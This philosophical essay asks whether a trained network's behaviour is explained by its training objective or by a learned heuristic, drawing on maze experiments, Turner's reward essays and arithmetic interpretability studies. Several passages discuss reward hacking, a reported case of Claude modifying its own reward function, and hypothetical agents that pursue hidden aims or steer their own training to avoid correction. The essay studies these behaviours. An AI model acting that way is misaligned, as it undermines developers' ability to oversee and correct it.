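# When explaining a neural network's behaviour requires its training objective, and when a learned heuristic is enough

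## The question and four ways an explanation can refer to the objective

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training changes those parameters in many small steps, each meant to improve the network's score on some task. The trained network often behaves as if it followed a rule of thumb that usually improved the score. When the network later does something odd, we can explain it by the rule of thumb alone, or we can also include the score and the reasons the rule improved it. Whether we need to include the score is partly a question about networks and partly an old question about explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that the accounts of explanation philosophers of science developed for other phenomena can be applied unchanged to networks. Each account has something to be explained, something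 that explains it, and a process that connects the two. The dispute is about whether the training score is part of what explains the network's behaviour.

In a toy example, a designer trains an agent, here a program that chooses moves, in 100 small mazes. Each maze has one fork, where the agent can go left or right, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the exit and 0 otherwise. The exit is to the right in 95 of the mazes and to the left in the other 5. After training, the agent turns right at every fork. The designer then puts it in a new maze with the exit on the left, and it turns right and ends up against a wall. Why did it turn right?

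We could explain why a network turned right by saying that it always turns right, or by saying that training rewarded it for reaching exits, which were nearly always on the right. Both explanations seem to be true.

This invented case resembles a well-known experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a cartoon mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still ran to the corner. It kept using location as a guide even when location was an imperfect guide in the training mazes. In a different game, where a coin normally sat at the far right of the level, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin. So 5 exceptions in 100 might in practice be enough to teach an agent to look for the exit, although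 the toy case stipulates that they were not.

### Training, heuristics and mechanisms

Most of a network's parameters are *weights*, numbers that fix how strongly one unit of the network influences the next. A *loss* is a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the correct one, so lower is better. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

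θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight and η for the size of the step. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of a language model that receives the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to "unhappy in its own". The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and gradient descent adjusts the weights so that "way" becomes more probable.

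In reinforcement learning, which produced the mouse, there is no correct output to copy. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. In both cases, the *training objective* is the quantity that training adjusts the weights to lower (a loss) or raise (a reward).

In the toy case, such an objective can produce an agent that always turns right. Suppose that early in training the network cannot tell where the exit is, and turns right with probability p. Its expected reward is 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.9p. The reward rises with p, so training pushes p towards 1, and the agent then averages 0.95 per maze. An agent that looked for the exit would average 1, but training would first have to produce a way of detecting exits, which would improve the result in only 5 mazes in 100. "Turn right" is a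 *learned heuristic*, a simple input-output rule that a trained network carries out and that usually, but not always, serves the objective. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to pick up such substitutes partly because they tend to be easier to learn than the objective.

What the designer wanted is a separate matter. In another of their mazes Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, and afterwards offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Was that a mistake? *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a closer study of the same set-up, answers with a conditional: it was, if the designer meant the goal to be a line. The only reward was +10 on reaching the goal, and during training the goal was always both yellow and a line, so nothing in the reward settles the point.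 (The terminology can mislead here, since Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective".)

The reward can also visibly differ from what the designer wants. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on what training selects for, describes a coding agent rewarded for the number of tests its code passes. If some tests are faulty, the agent is rewarded for passing those too, which no developer wants. Researchers call such failures reward hacking, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) connects them with the difficulty of specifying exactly which behaviour is desirable. The maze agent's failure is different. Its designer wanted it to reach exits and rewarded it for doing so, but it learned to turn right.

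Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, would want to find the *mechanism* inside the agent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism, following philosophy of science, as entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. In a network, the entities are units, weights and activations (the values the units take for a particular input), and the activities are the computations that link them. A *circuit* is a mechanism that researchers have traced in the weights and activations. In the maze agent, they might find a unit that responds to forks, a strong connection from that unit to the output "right", and no path to the output from anything that responds to the exit.

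A narrower definition of "mechanistic", which *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports from recent work on causal interpretability, requires a complete causal pathway from the network's inputs to its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also require a causal chain without gaps. They contrast this with "telic" explanation, which appeals to a purpose or function, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. By that standard, "the right turn is there for reaching exits" is not part of a mechanistic explanation. The objective also doesn't reveal the mechanism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it a fallacy to suppose that redescribing a language model as a next-token predictor could settle questions about what goes on inside it.

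*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described which mechanisms networks have learned, and that much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form. The question is whether a complete trace of the circuit from fork to right turn, which would not include exits or rewards, would leave anything unexplained.

### Four things "because of the objective" can mean

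Part of the difficulty is that people who bring the objective into an explanation make different claims, at least four of which are worth separating. This division is a working tool, not an established taxonomy.

The simplest way to refer to the objective is as a **past cause** that shaped the weights. Rewarding the agent for reaching exits changed the weights step by step until the agent turned right. Nothing about the reward has to remain after training. The designer can delete the reward code and the agent will still turn right. The claim becomes a *selection explanation* when it adds that training kept the right-turning because it served the objective. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the general principle that internal patterns gain influence during training when their effects on behaviour cause training to strengthen them.

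A much stronger claim is that the agent has a **represented objective**, one that the network encodes internally and uses to choose its output. This claim is about what happens at the fork, and it can be false even if the agent's history is exactly as described. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. Applied to the exit, the first requires the activations to carry information about where it is. The second requires the network to use that information, so that removing it would damage performance. The third requires that misrepresentation be possible, so someone who altered the activations should be able to make the agent act as if the exit were somewhere else. The toy agent fails the second criterion, whatever information its activations carry, because its turn does not depend on the exit's position.

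Real networks can be less simple than the toy agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking networks, which had trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 × 5 region. About halfway through the network, they found eleven channels (grids of activations) that track the location of the cheese. When they set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value by hand, the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The control was only partial, and tracking the cheese does not mean that the network represents the reward for reaching it. Still, the network plainly used the goal's position at run time, which the toy agent does not do.

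Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, accepts the historical claim but rejects the claim that trained agents generally aim at reward. On this account, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", which leaves open what the agent learns. Turner argues that selecting for reward also selects for things that correlate with it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, for example, training selects just as much for reaching red objects, so selection alone gives no reason to think that the agent will pursue reward in particular. Turner restricts the essay to a family of methods that directly adjust an agent's action probabilities, and grants that reward can become an agent's target.

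An agent can also have a represented objective without any training. A programmer could write its weights by hand, with a unit that locates the exit and a rule for moving towards it. A represented objective need not match the training objective either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes mice trained to reach cheese and then scored, for evaluation only, on whether they reached the corner. The scores suggest that the mice kept the ability to pursue the corner in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, although training never rewarded them for reaching the corner itself. If such a mouse encodes a goal, it may well be the corner.

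Sometimes "the objective" is shorthand for the **summarised considerations**, the facts about the training situations that made following the heuristic serve the objective. For the maze agent, the main one is that 95 of the 100 exits were on the right. These facts are distinct from the objective and can change while it stays the same. In the earlier sum, let q be the share of training mazes with the exit on the right. The expected reward of an agent that cannot see the exit is then qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), and its slope in p is 2q − 1. With the same training procedure and reward, training produces a right-turner at q = 0.95, where the slope is 0.9, and a left-turner at q = 0.05, where it is −0.9. So "training rewarded it for reaching exits" does not explain why the agent turns right rather than left unless we add where the exits were.

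Such facts belong to the "computational level" in David Marr's scheme for analysing information-processing systems, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to networks. At this level, one asks what the goal of a computation is and why it is appropriate. But a rule can be appropriate for reasons that did not produce it. If a programmer had chosen "turn right" by tossing a coin, it would still be a good rule for the 95 mazes, but the mazes would not explain how the agent came by it. Training can also produce a habit that no reason supports, such as a small wobble before the fork that does not affect reward. Legal philosophers have long disputed whether a rule is anything more than a summary of the reasons behind it.

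Lastly, the objective can serve as a **standard** by which an output counts as an error or a part has a function. Calling the right turn a mistake compares it with the goal of reaching the exit, without making any claim about what caused it. Some philosophers, however, tie the standard to history. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, holds that a trait's function is the activity that led to its being reproduced or retained over its rivals in a population. He includes retention through trial-and-error learning. If an animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and repeats the lever-pulling because it brings food, then producing food becomes the function of lever-pulling. The theory distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose holding up glasses, and allows a part to have a function it cannot currently perform.

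By analogy, the maze agent's right-turning weights have the function of getting it to the exit. In the left-exit maze they fail to do this, so the output is an error, but the weights are not broken, just as healthy lungs are not broken when they fail under water. The analogy needs some care, because Garson offers a theory of biological functions and does not claim that it covers artifacts. Goldstein and Levinstein take a related step for language models. Some theories of mental representation require representations to come from an evolution-like process of selection, and they argue that training meets this requirement. Turner would resist treating reward as a standard, since in that essay reward "does not express relative goodness" and works only as a schedule of reinforcement. One can therefore accept the full causal account of how training produced the weights and still deny that reward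 is a standard for judging their output.

### Three answers, and what depends on them

There are three main answers to the question about the left-exit maze. The first is that the heuristic is enough, because once we know that the agent turns right at every fork, knowing the objective doesn't help us predict what it will do (philosophers say that the heuristic *screens off* the objective). The second is that the explanation must include the objective, because "it always turns right" doesn't explain why the network has that rule at all. The third is that the two explanations answer different questions. The heuristic explains why the agent turned right rather than left in this maze, while the objective, together with the training mazes, explains why it acquired this rule rather than another.

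Someone who explains the turn by the heuristic alone can accept that the objective was a past cause and that the turn was an error, but they deny that either fact is needed to explain the turn.

The choice starts to matter when the mazes change. On the training mazes, the right-turner reaches 95 exits and an agent that looks for the exit reaches 100, so a designer who saw only a rough success rate might not know which of the two she had. On 100 new mazes, 95 of them with the exit on the left, the right-turner reaches 5 exits and the exit-seeker reaches all 100. Anyone who had explained the good training scores by saying that the agent was trying to reach exits would have predicted 100 for both. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a sequel to the essay on behavioural selection, argues that for AI systems in general, very similar or even identical behaviour in training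 can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

An explanation that stops at a heuristic is only as good as the heuristic it names, and several heuristics can fit the same behaviour. The agent in the coin game might have learned to move right or to move towards the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could favour "move right". No single short rule fits the cheese-seeking network that Mini and colleagues examined. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, guessing "cheese" every time was correct in 71.4% of them, so "it goes to the corner" would have been a poor prediction. A statistical model with three distances as inputs, two of them measuring how far the cheese was from the point of choice, reached 82.4%. An accurate heuristic may therefore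 be much more complicated than "turn right".

Even an accurate description of a heuristic is not enough for some predictions. Suppose the designer plans to train a new agent on mazes whose exits are equally often on the left and right. The heuristic "turn right" doesn't help predict what this agent will learn, but the objective and the positions of the exits do. At q = 0.5 the slope is zero, so training no longer favours either direction, and an agent can reach more than half of the exits only by finding out where they are.

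## The view that explanation can stop at the heuristic

People who think an explanation can stop at the heuristic start from the claim that the heuristic screens off the objective, meaning that once we know the heuristic, knowing the objective gives us no further information about the behaviour. Their best argument for this claim is about the network's weights, and it applies to heuristics only under a certain condition.

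### Screening off

A trained network is a fixed function. If x is the input, w the weights and y the output, then y = f(x; w). The training objective helped to set w, but it does not appear in the function, so once we know w it has no other way of affecting y. With O for the objective, we can write this as

P(y | x, w, O) = P(y | x, w)

Once we know the input and the weights, learning the objective doesn't change the probability of an output, so the weights are said to screen off the objective. This also holds for a language model that draws its next word at random, because the input and the weights fix the probabilities and the draw doesn't depend on how the training went. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post from the AI company Anthropic, likewise places the results of training inside the model, saying that models learn strategies during training and that the computations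 behind each word encode them.

However, the weights have to stay fixed. *Two notions of a goal* contrasts agents that stop training at some point and then only choose actions with continual learners, such as people, who keep learning while they act. For a continual learner, the equation still holds at each moment with that moment's weights. But we can't predict from today's weights what the agent will do next month unless we also know which of its actions will bring reward.

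A heuristic makes the objective redundant for prediction only if it describes exactly what the network does. "Turn right" describes the toy agent exactly. Suppose another agent, also trained to reach exits, turns right in 90 of 100 new mazes and left in the other 10. "It usually turns right" gives a 10% chance of a left turn in every maze. Someone who knew the objective would think to check where the exits were, and might find that 20 mazes had the exit on the left and that all 10 left turns happened in those. The chance of a left turn is then 50% in those mazes and zero in the rest. Knowing the objective improved the prediction by leading the observer to a better heuristic, but once the observer has that heuristic, the objective is redundant.

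The argument proves that the causal account of this particular output, from the fork to the right turn, is complete without the reward. It does not prove that the objective explains nothing, because a complete description of any stage of a process screens off all the earlier stages. In a layered network, the activations in the last layer before the output, together with the weights after them, determine the output, so they screen off the input. If we left out everything that a later stage screens off, we would have to leave the fork out of the explanation of why the agent turned right there.

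So anyone who wants the explanation to go back to the fork but no further needs another reason to stop there. The obvious reason is that we asked about this run of the network, which starts with the input. That seems a fair answer to that question, but the argument doesn't answer the separate question of why the weights have these values.

### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose that a random number generator sets the weights of a second network and, by chance, produces exactly the weights of the trained agent. In the left-exit maze, both networks turn right. If we cut the connection from the unit that detects forks to the output "right", both stop turning right. No experiment on the networks themselves could show which one had been trained. It is hard to see how the explanations of the two turns could differ. Since only one of the networks has a training objective, the objective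 seems to belong in neither explanation.

Even if the designer trained both further on the same additional mazes with the same procedure, their weights would change in the same way. They differ in what would happen if we repeated the processes that made them. Training a new agent on the 100 mazes would probably produce another right-turner, whereas running the generator again would almost certainly produce different weights. If, as Garson holds, a part's function depends on its selection history, they may also differ in whether the turn counts as a failure.

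A behaviour that arises by chance is less troubling if it is a simple rule than if it is a complicated skill. Many settings of the weights make an agent turn right, so it would not be very surprising if a random network did so. Subtraction is complicated enough that we would be astonished to find it in a random network, and we would want to know how it got there. Even so, each of the network's answers could be fully explained without that history.

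### Turner's argument about reward

Screening off would be less important if reward were the agent's represented objective, because it would then be among the causes of the output. Turner's case against expecting this, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rests on what reward does during training. REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner discusses, has in its simplest form this update:

θ_new = θ_old + η R ∇ log π(a | s)

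Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. R only scales the update to the network's weights, and the agent does not receive it as an input. When the maze agent turns right and reaches the exit, R is 1 and the right turn becomes more probable. When it ends up against a wall, R is 0 and the weights stay the same.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" so that it doesn't sound like something the agent enjoys. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the computations that led to the button press, which were those for recognising trash and picking it up. Unless the robot was already choosing its actions because of the button, training had no button-seeking computation to strengthen.

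Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives) without producing creatures that aim at it. Another objection cites theorems showing that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

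By 2025, language models were often hard-coding the answers to tests instead of writing working programs, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the 2022 essay. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* replies that it doesn't, because finding an unintended way to score well differs from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner withdraws one argument from the 2022 essay, which assumed that agents would not have learned about reward early in training, so there would be no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicts that it won't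 arise spontaneously from this kind of training.

Some commenters on the 2025 post were not satisfied. One thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", sometimes in strange ways that training never explicitly rewarded. This commenter also thought that what the models treat as the task is closer to the reward than to what people intended. If so, something resembling the objective influences the model when it acts, even if the reward signal does not. Turner also concedes that we cannot reliably test why a model took an action, since different motivations can produce the same behaviour.

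If Turner is right, the objective affects these agents only through their training history, and we don't need that history to predict their behaviour once we know their weights. But this only partly supports the view that explanation can stop at the heuristic, because Turner still explains what an agent pursues by what training reinforced. The 2025 post ends with a call to understand models' behaviour "not by definition, but by training".

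### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Stopping at the heuristic is appealing partly because the standards of interpretability research concern what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions that its explanations must meet.

An explanation must be *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the neural network and not the larger software system that picks a word from the network's probabilities, supplies prompts or runs tools. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading its written reasoning is system-level. The explanation must also be *ontic*, meaning that it consists of real entities, such as weights and activations, and not idealisations that merely help us predict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a non-ontic explanation is some work that appeals to the hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits.

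The *causal-mechanistic* condition requires the gapless chain of causes described earlier. Correlations, such as the one between temperature and ice-cream sales, don't satisfy it, and neither do general laws, so "Agents trained in these mazes tend to turn right" would not qualify. Finally, the explanation must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some result could show it to be wrong. If we cut the connection from the fork unit and the agent still turned right, we would have to give up the explanation that relied on that connection.

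Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the activations along the way. Naming the heuristic isn't enough for explanatory faithfulness. If a network works out where the exit is, then ignores the result and turns right, "turn right" would predict its behaviour perfectly but miss most of its computation. Someone who stops at the heuristic should therefore also explain how the network carries it out, which requires more detail about the network but not about its training.

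But the definition can't show that a good explanation should leave out the objective. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer it to define a field, and say that other kinds of interpretability can be useful. They also hold that the best explanation depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to monitor a model may need less detail than one who wants a guarantee about its behaviour.

### Functions without a history

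Interpretability researchers often say what a part of a network is *for*, which sounds like an appeal to purpose. In his 1975 paper *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins gave an account of such statements that doesn't depend on the part's history. He held that a part's function is what it can do that helps explain some capacity of the system containing it. The heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. Cummins rejected the assumption that the point of stating a part's function is to explain why the part is there.

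On this account, the function of the maze agent's fork unit is to detect forks, because detecting them helps to explain how the agent turns right at them. The unit has this function in both the trained network and its random twin, so we can say what each part contributes without mentioning rewards.

One problem with Cummins's account is that it also assigns functions to parts that contribute to failures. In left-exit mazes the agent reliably runs into a wall, and the fork unit helps to explain that capacity too, so relative to that capacity the unit has the function of helping the agent hit walls. Cummins can answer that such analyses are worth giving only when a complicated organisation of simple parts produces a much more sophisticated capacity, which is not true of hitting a wall. But a network could also go wrong in a very sophisticated way. The account also makes it awkward to say that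 a broken part still has a function it can no longer perform. To call the wrong turn an error, someone who relies on Cummins functions has to find a standard elsewhere, such as in what the designer wanted.

### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a harder case for stopping at the heuristic than the maze agent, which is very simple. A language model that completes "226 − 68 =" with 158 might be following a procedure like the one children learn, remembering the answer, or doing something else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) without giving them any extra training in arithmetic.

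To find the important components, the researchers ran a model on one problem while replacing a single component's activations with those it had produced for a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". A component was important if this made the original answer less likely or the other answer more likely. In Llama3-8B, a few components called attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Layers of neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer there. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave to the correct answer. The circuit needed only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer.

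They then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to different pairs of numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when a number had certain digits or left a certain remainder on division, or when the two numbers were equal. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as carrying out a heuristic if the heuristic covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation carried out some heuristic.

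None of these rules could produce 158 alone, but together they can. For example, of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The model combines the rules by adding scores rather than eliminating candidates one by one. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

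To test whether the heuristics caused the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the heuristic covered fell by an average of 29%, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from different stages of training, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the researchers examined.

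This is good evidence that we can explain a correct answer by heuristics without mentioning the training objective. But the researchers needed to know the correct answers, because they measured many neurons' contributions by how much these raised the score of the correct result, and some of the heuristics are defined by ranges or patterns of correct results. The study therefore used arithmetical correctness as a standard, though not as a cause of the model's answers. This standard differs slightly from the training objective, which was to predict the next word in ordinary text, where sums are sometimes wrong. Describing the circuit also doesn't explain why thousands of separate rules tend to favour the same number.

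Other researchers doubt that heuristics are the whole mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units digits across a wide range of models, and concludes that models use structured arithmetic processes as well as heuristics. These groups appear even in models that split numbers into tokens differently, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that treat a multi-digit number as one token, and warned that models with single-digit tokens might work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* also describes earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. For 47 + 38, a rough total in the eighties and a last digit of 5 leave only 85. This process could reasonably be called either an algorithm or two heuristics.

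Models' errors are further evidence that they use heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews research showing that some models that are good at ordinary addition do badly when the problem uses unfamiliar symbols, or give different answers to A + B and B + A. A model that had learned a general procedure should not make these errors. Still, the same heuristic can work across different ways of writing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared problems in symbols, words and computer code in three Llama models, and found that the same neurons mostly carried out the same heuristics in all three forms. Agreement was high for every operation, though lower when the comparison required exactly the same family of heuristic.

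The case for leaving out the objective doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. If a model adds digit by digit and carries the one, its weights still perform that computation on the input, and they screen off the objective just as well. The explanation should then stop at the algorithm, and it would be a mistake to call that algorithm a heuristic.

### Whether "it is all heuristics" can be wrong

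A more ambitious hypothesis is that everything neural networks do comes from combinations of heuristics. But this would be true whatever we found, because any computation can be broken down into simple steps if we allow enough of them. That includes the computations of a network that makes long-term plans or pursues its reward, so the hypothesis doesn't predict whether a future network will do either.

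A defender can admit this and reply that the claim worth testing is that people will be able to understand the heuristics. Suppose a model can decode a message in which every letter has been shifted several places along the alphabet. The defender would expect to find parts of the network that turn a into b or b into c, and other parts that chain these steps together. Researchers could test this by looking for such parts, and they might not find them.

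But the hypothesis doesn't imply that we could understand the whole network. Each logic gate in a computer is simple, yet we can't understand a program by looking at millions of gates. To make real predictions, a defender of the hypothesis would have to add limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others. It may be sensible to wait for more experiments before setting these limits, but until someone sets them, the general hypothesis is more a research programme than an explanation.

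The arithmetic hypothesis is in a better position because Nikankin and colleagues said in advance what should happen when they switched neurons off. One of their guesses, that the model might make mistakes when too few heuristics applied to a problem, was wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong, which suggests that the heuristics applied but their combined effect was too weak.

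Even so, simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures, so the evidence probably makes networks look more heuristic than they are. The researchers chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people can recognise, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They also inspected the 9% of important neurons that matched none of these types, but could not clearly identify what those neurons responded to.

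## The view that explanation must go on to the objective

Describing the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B does not explain why so many separate rules favour the same answer. Those who think an explanation must go on to the objective can explain this by pointing out that training adjusted all the neurons to lower the same loss, on text in which most arithmetic is correct. On their view, this history is part of why the model answers 158 when it subtracts 68 from 226.

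### Why training keeps a heuristic

The most direct argument is that a heuristic is in the network because it lowered the loss. For a small enough step of gradient descent,

L(θ_new) ≈ L(θ_old) − η‖∇L(θ_old)‖²

The squared length of the slope can't be negative, so each such step lowers the loss unless the slope is already zero. In practice, training estimates the slope from a sample of examples, so individual steps can raise the loss. A critic commenting on Turner's 2022 essay argued that if model A gets a lower loss than model B, that is "a strong prima facie and mechanistic explanation" of why gradient descent would learn A.

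Turner replied that an explanation by lower loss isn't mechanistic. A mechanistic explanation gives the causal chain that produces something, whereas the lower loss only gives us a reason, though possibly a good one, to expect it. Turner seems right, because gradient descent never compares two finished models. In the toy mazes, an exit-seeker would earn more reward than the right-turner, but training still produces the right-turner. However, a weaker form of the critic's claim still holds. At each step, turning right a little more often increased the reward, and that increase moved the weights. The objective is therefore involved at every step of the causal chain, even though the chain doesn't always lead to the best model.

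Reinforcement learning complicates this further, because the agent's own choices determine what it learns from. Turner describes an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, worth a reward of 1 each, and that could now enter a maze to get a blueberry worth 100. If the agent can foresee that getting the blueberry would lead training to turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it may stay out of the maze to keep getting raspberries. Training then never strengthens the better-rewarded behaviour, because it never occurs. Another commenter found this implausible, since an agent that can predict the update should also be able to predict the larger reward, and would presumably go for it.

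Someone who stops at the heuristic can accept all of this but say that it explains the weights, not the output. One reply is that we usually, though not always, count the cause of a cause as part of an explanation. If a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives, the boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival. But it would be odd to say that he survived because of the boulder, since it made his survival less likely overall. Training raised the probability of a right turn at a fork from about a half to nearly 1, so this reason for rejecting the boulder as an explanation doesn't apply to training.

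Philosophers of biology have had a similar dispute about natural selection. Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any particular child can. Sober thought that natural selection likewise explains the make-up of a population but not the traits of its members. Others, notably Karen Neander, disagreed. Gradient descent looks more like teaching the children than admitting them. Before training, the network turned right half the time, and training changed that same network so that it now turns right at every fork. So even someone who agrees with Sober about evolution can accept that training explains a trait of this particular network.

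### How reward changes the influence of motivations

The essay on behavioural selection from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses this kind of argument to predict what AI systems will be motivated to do. It treats a system's behaviour as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, computations inside the network that influence its actions, sometimes only in certain situations. A pattern has a lot of influence if the system would often act differently without it. Each action receives some reward, and training strengthens the patterns that contributed to well-rewarded actions.

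We can work this out for the maze agent by giving it two patterns, "turn right" with strength a and "go towards the exit" with strength b. Let s be 1 when the exit is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and let d, between 0 and 1, measure how well the network can detect the exit. Suppose the agent turns right with probability

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bds))

At the start both strengths are zero, so the agent turns right half the time. With 95 exits in 100 on the right, the expected reward has a slope of 0.225 in a, the strength of "turn right", and 0.25d in b, the strength of "go towards the exit". If the network could already detect exits perfectly (d = 1), "go towards the exit" would gain strength slightly faster than "turn right". If d is only 0.1, the slope in b is 0.025, and "turn right" gains strength nine times as fast.

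The early lead also tends to last. By the time a reaches 4, with b still near zero, the agent turns right 98% of the time and the slope in b is about a fourteenth of what it was. In right-exit mazes the agent has little left to gain, and in left-exit mazes it turns left too rarely to earn much of the reward that would strengthen the other pattern. This simple version holds d fixed, whereas real training could also improve the detector. So the reward explains the agent's habit in some detail, but only together with the positions of the exits and what the network could detect when training began.

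Suppose that training does produce an agent that reaches all 100 exits. It might want to reach exits. It might instead want reward, and go to exits because it expects to get reward there. Or it might have some long-term aim that has nothing to do with mazes, and go to exits because it expects training to change its aim if it doesn't. All three agents would earn a reward of 1 in every maze, so the reward that scales each update can't by itself favour one motivation over another. To predict which one training produces, we would need to know something else, such as which is easiest to learn or which the agent had first.

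Agents with these three motivations would not always earn the same reward if the reward were sometimes wrong. If a faulty sensor also gave a reward for touching a certain wall, an agent that wanted reward and knew about the fault could earn at least as much as one that wanted exits, and more in any maze where the wall was easier to reach. Turner's critic emphasised this point, arguing that rewards match the intended task perfectly only if developers take extraordinary care. So knowing the objective in detail, including its faults, can narrow down the possible motivations.

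### Tasks that only some mechanisms can solve

The argument from selection is about how a network came to have its features. A different argument is that any system able to do a certain task would need those features. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, develop this argument to explain why neurons in the primate visual system respond as they do.

Researchers trained networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories without showing them any data from brains, yet the networks' activations predicted how real neurons respond to images. Intermediate layers best predicted an intermediate visual area of the brain, and layers near the top best predicted the area most involved in recognising objects. Networks without this training did worse, and so did layers that corresponded to a different brain area. Cao and Yamins argue that the success of these predictions would be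 a kind of miracle if the training task had nothing to do with it. They think the brain and the networks came to be alike because both have to recognise objects and there are few good ways to do so.

Their "contravariance principle" states the general idea. Task A is harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. If S_A is the set of systems that solve A, and S_B the set that solve B, then

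S_A ⊆ S_B

so a harder task leaves fewer possible mechanisms, or at least no more. Cao and Yamins admit that this is a tautology, but it has a practical consequence. Very different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, so the fact that a network does this says little about how it works. Far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. To find out why a brain or a network has a certain structure, we should therefore study it on a hard task, although scientists usually prefer to simplify.

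The toy mazes illustrate the principle. Both the right-turner and the exit-seeker can reach at least 95 of the 100 exits. Of the two, only the exit-seeker can reach all 100, though an agent that had memorised every maze could too. Also requiring success in new mazes rules out the memoriser. The toy agent only ever managed the easiest of these tasks, so the task can't explain much about its mechanism.

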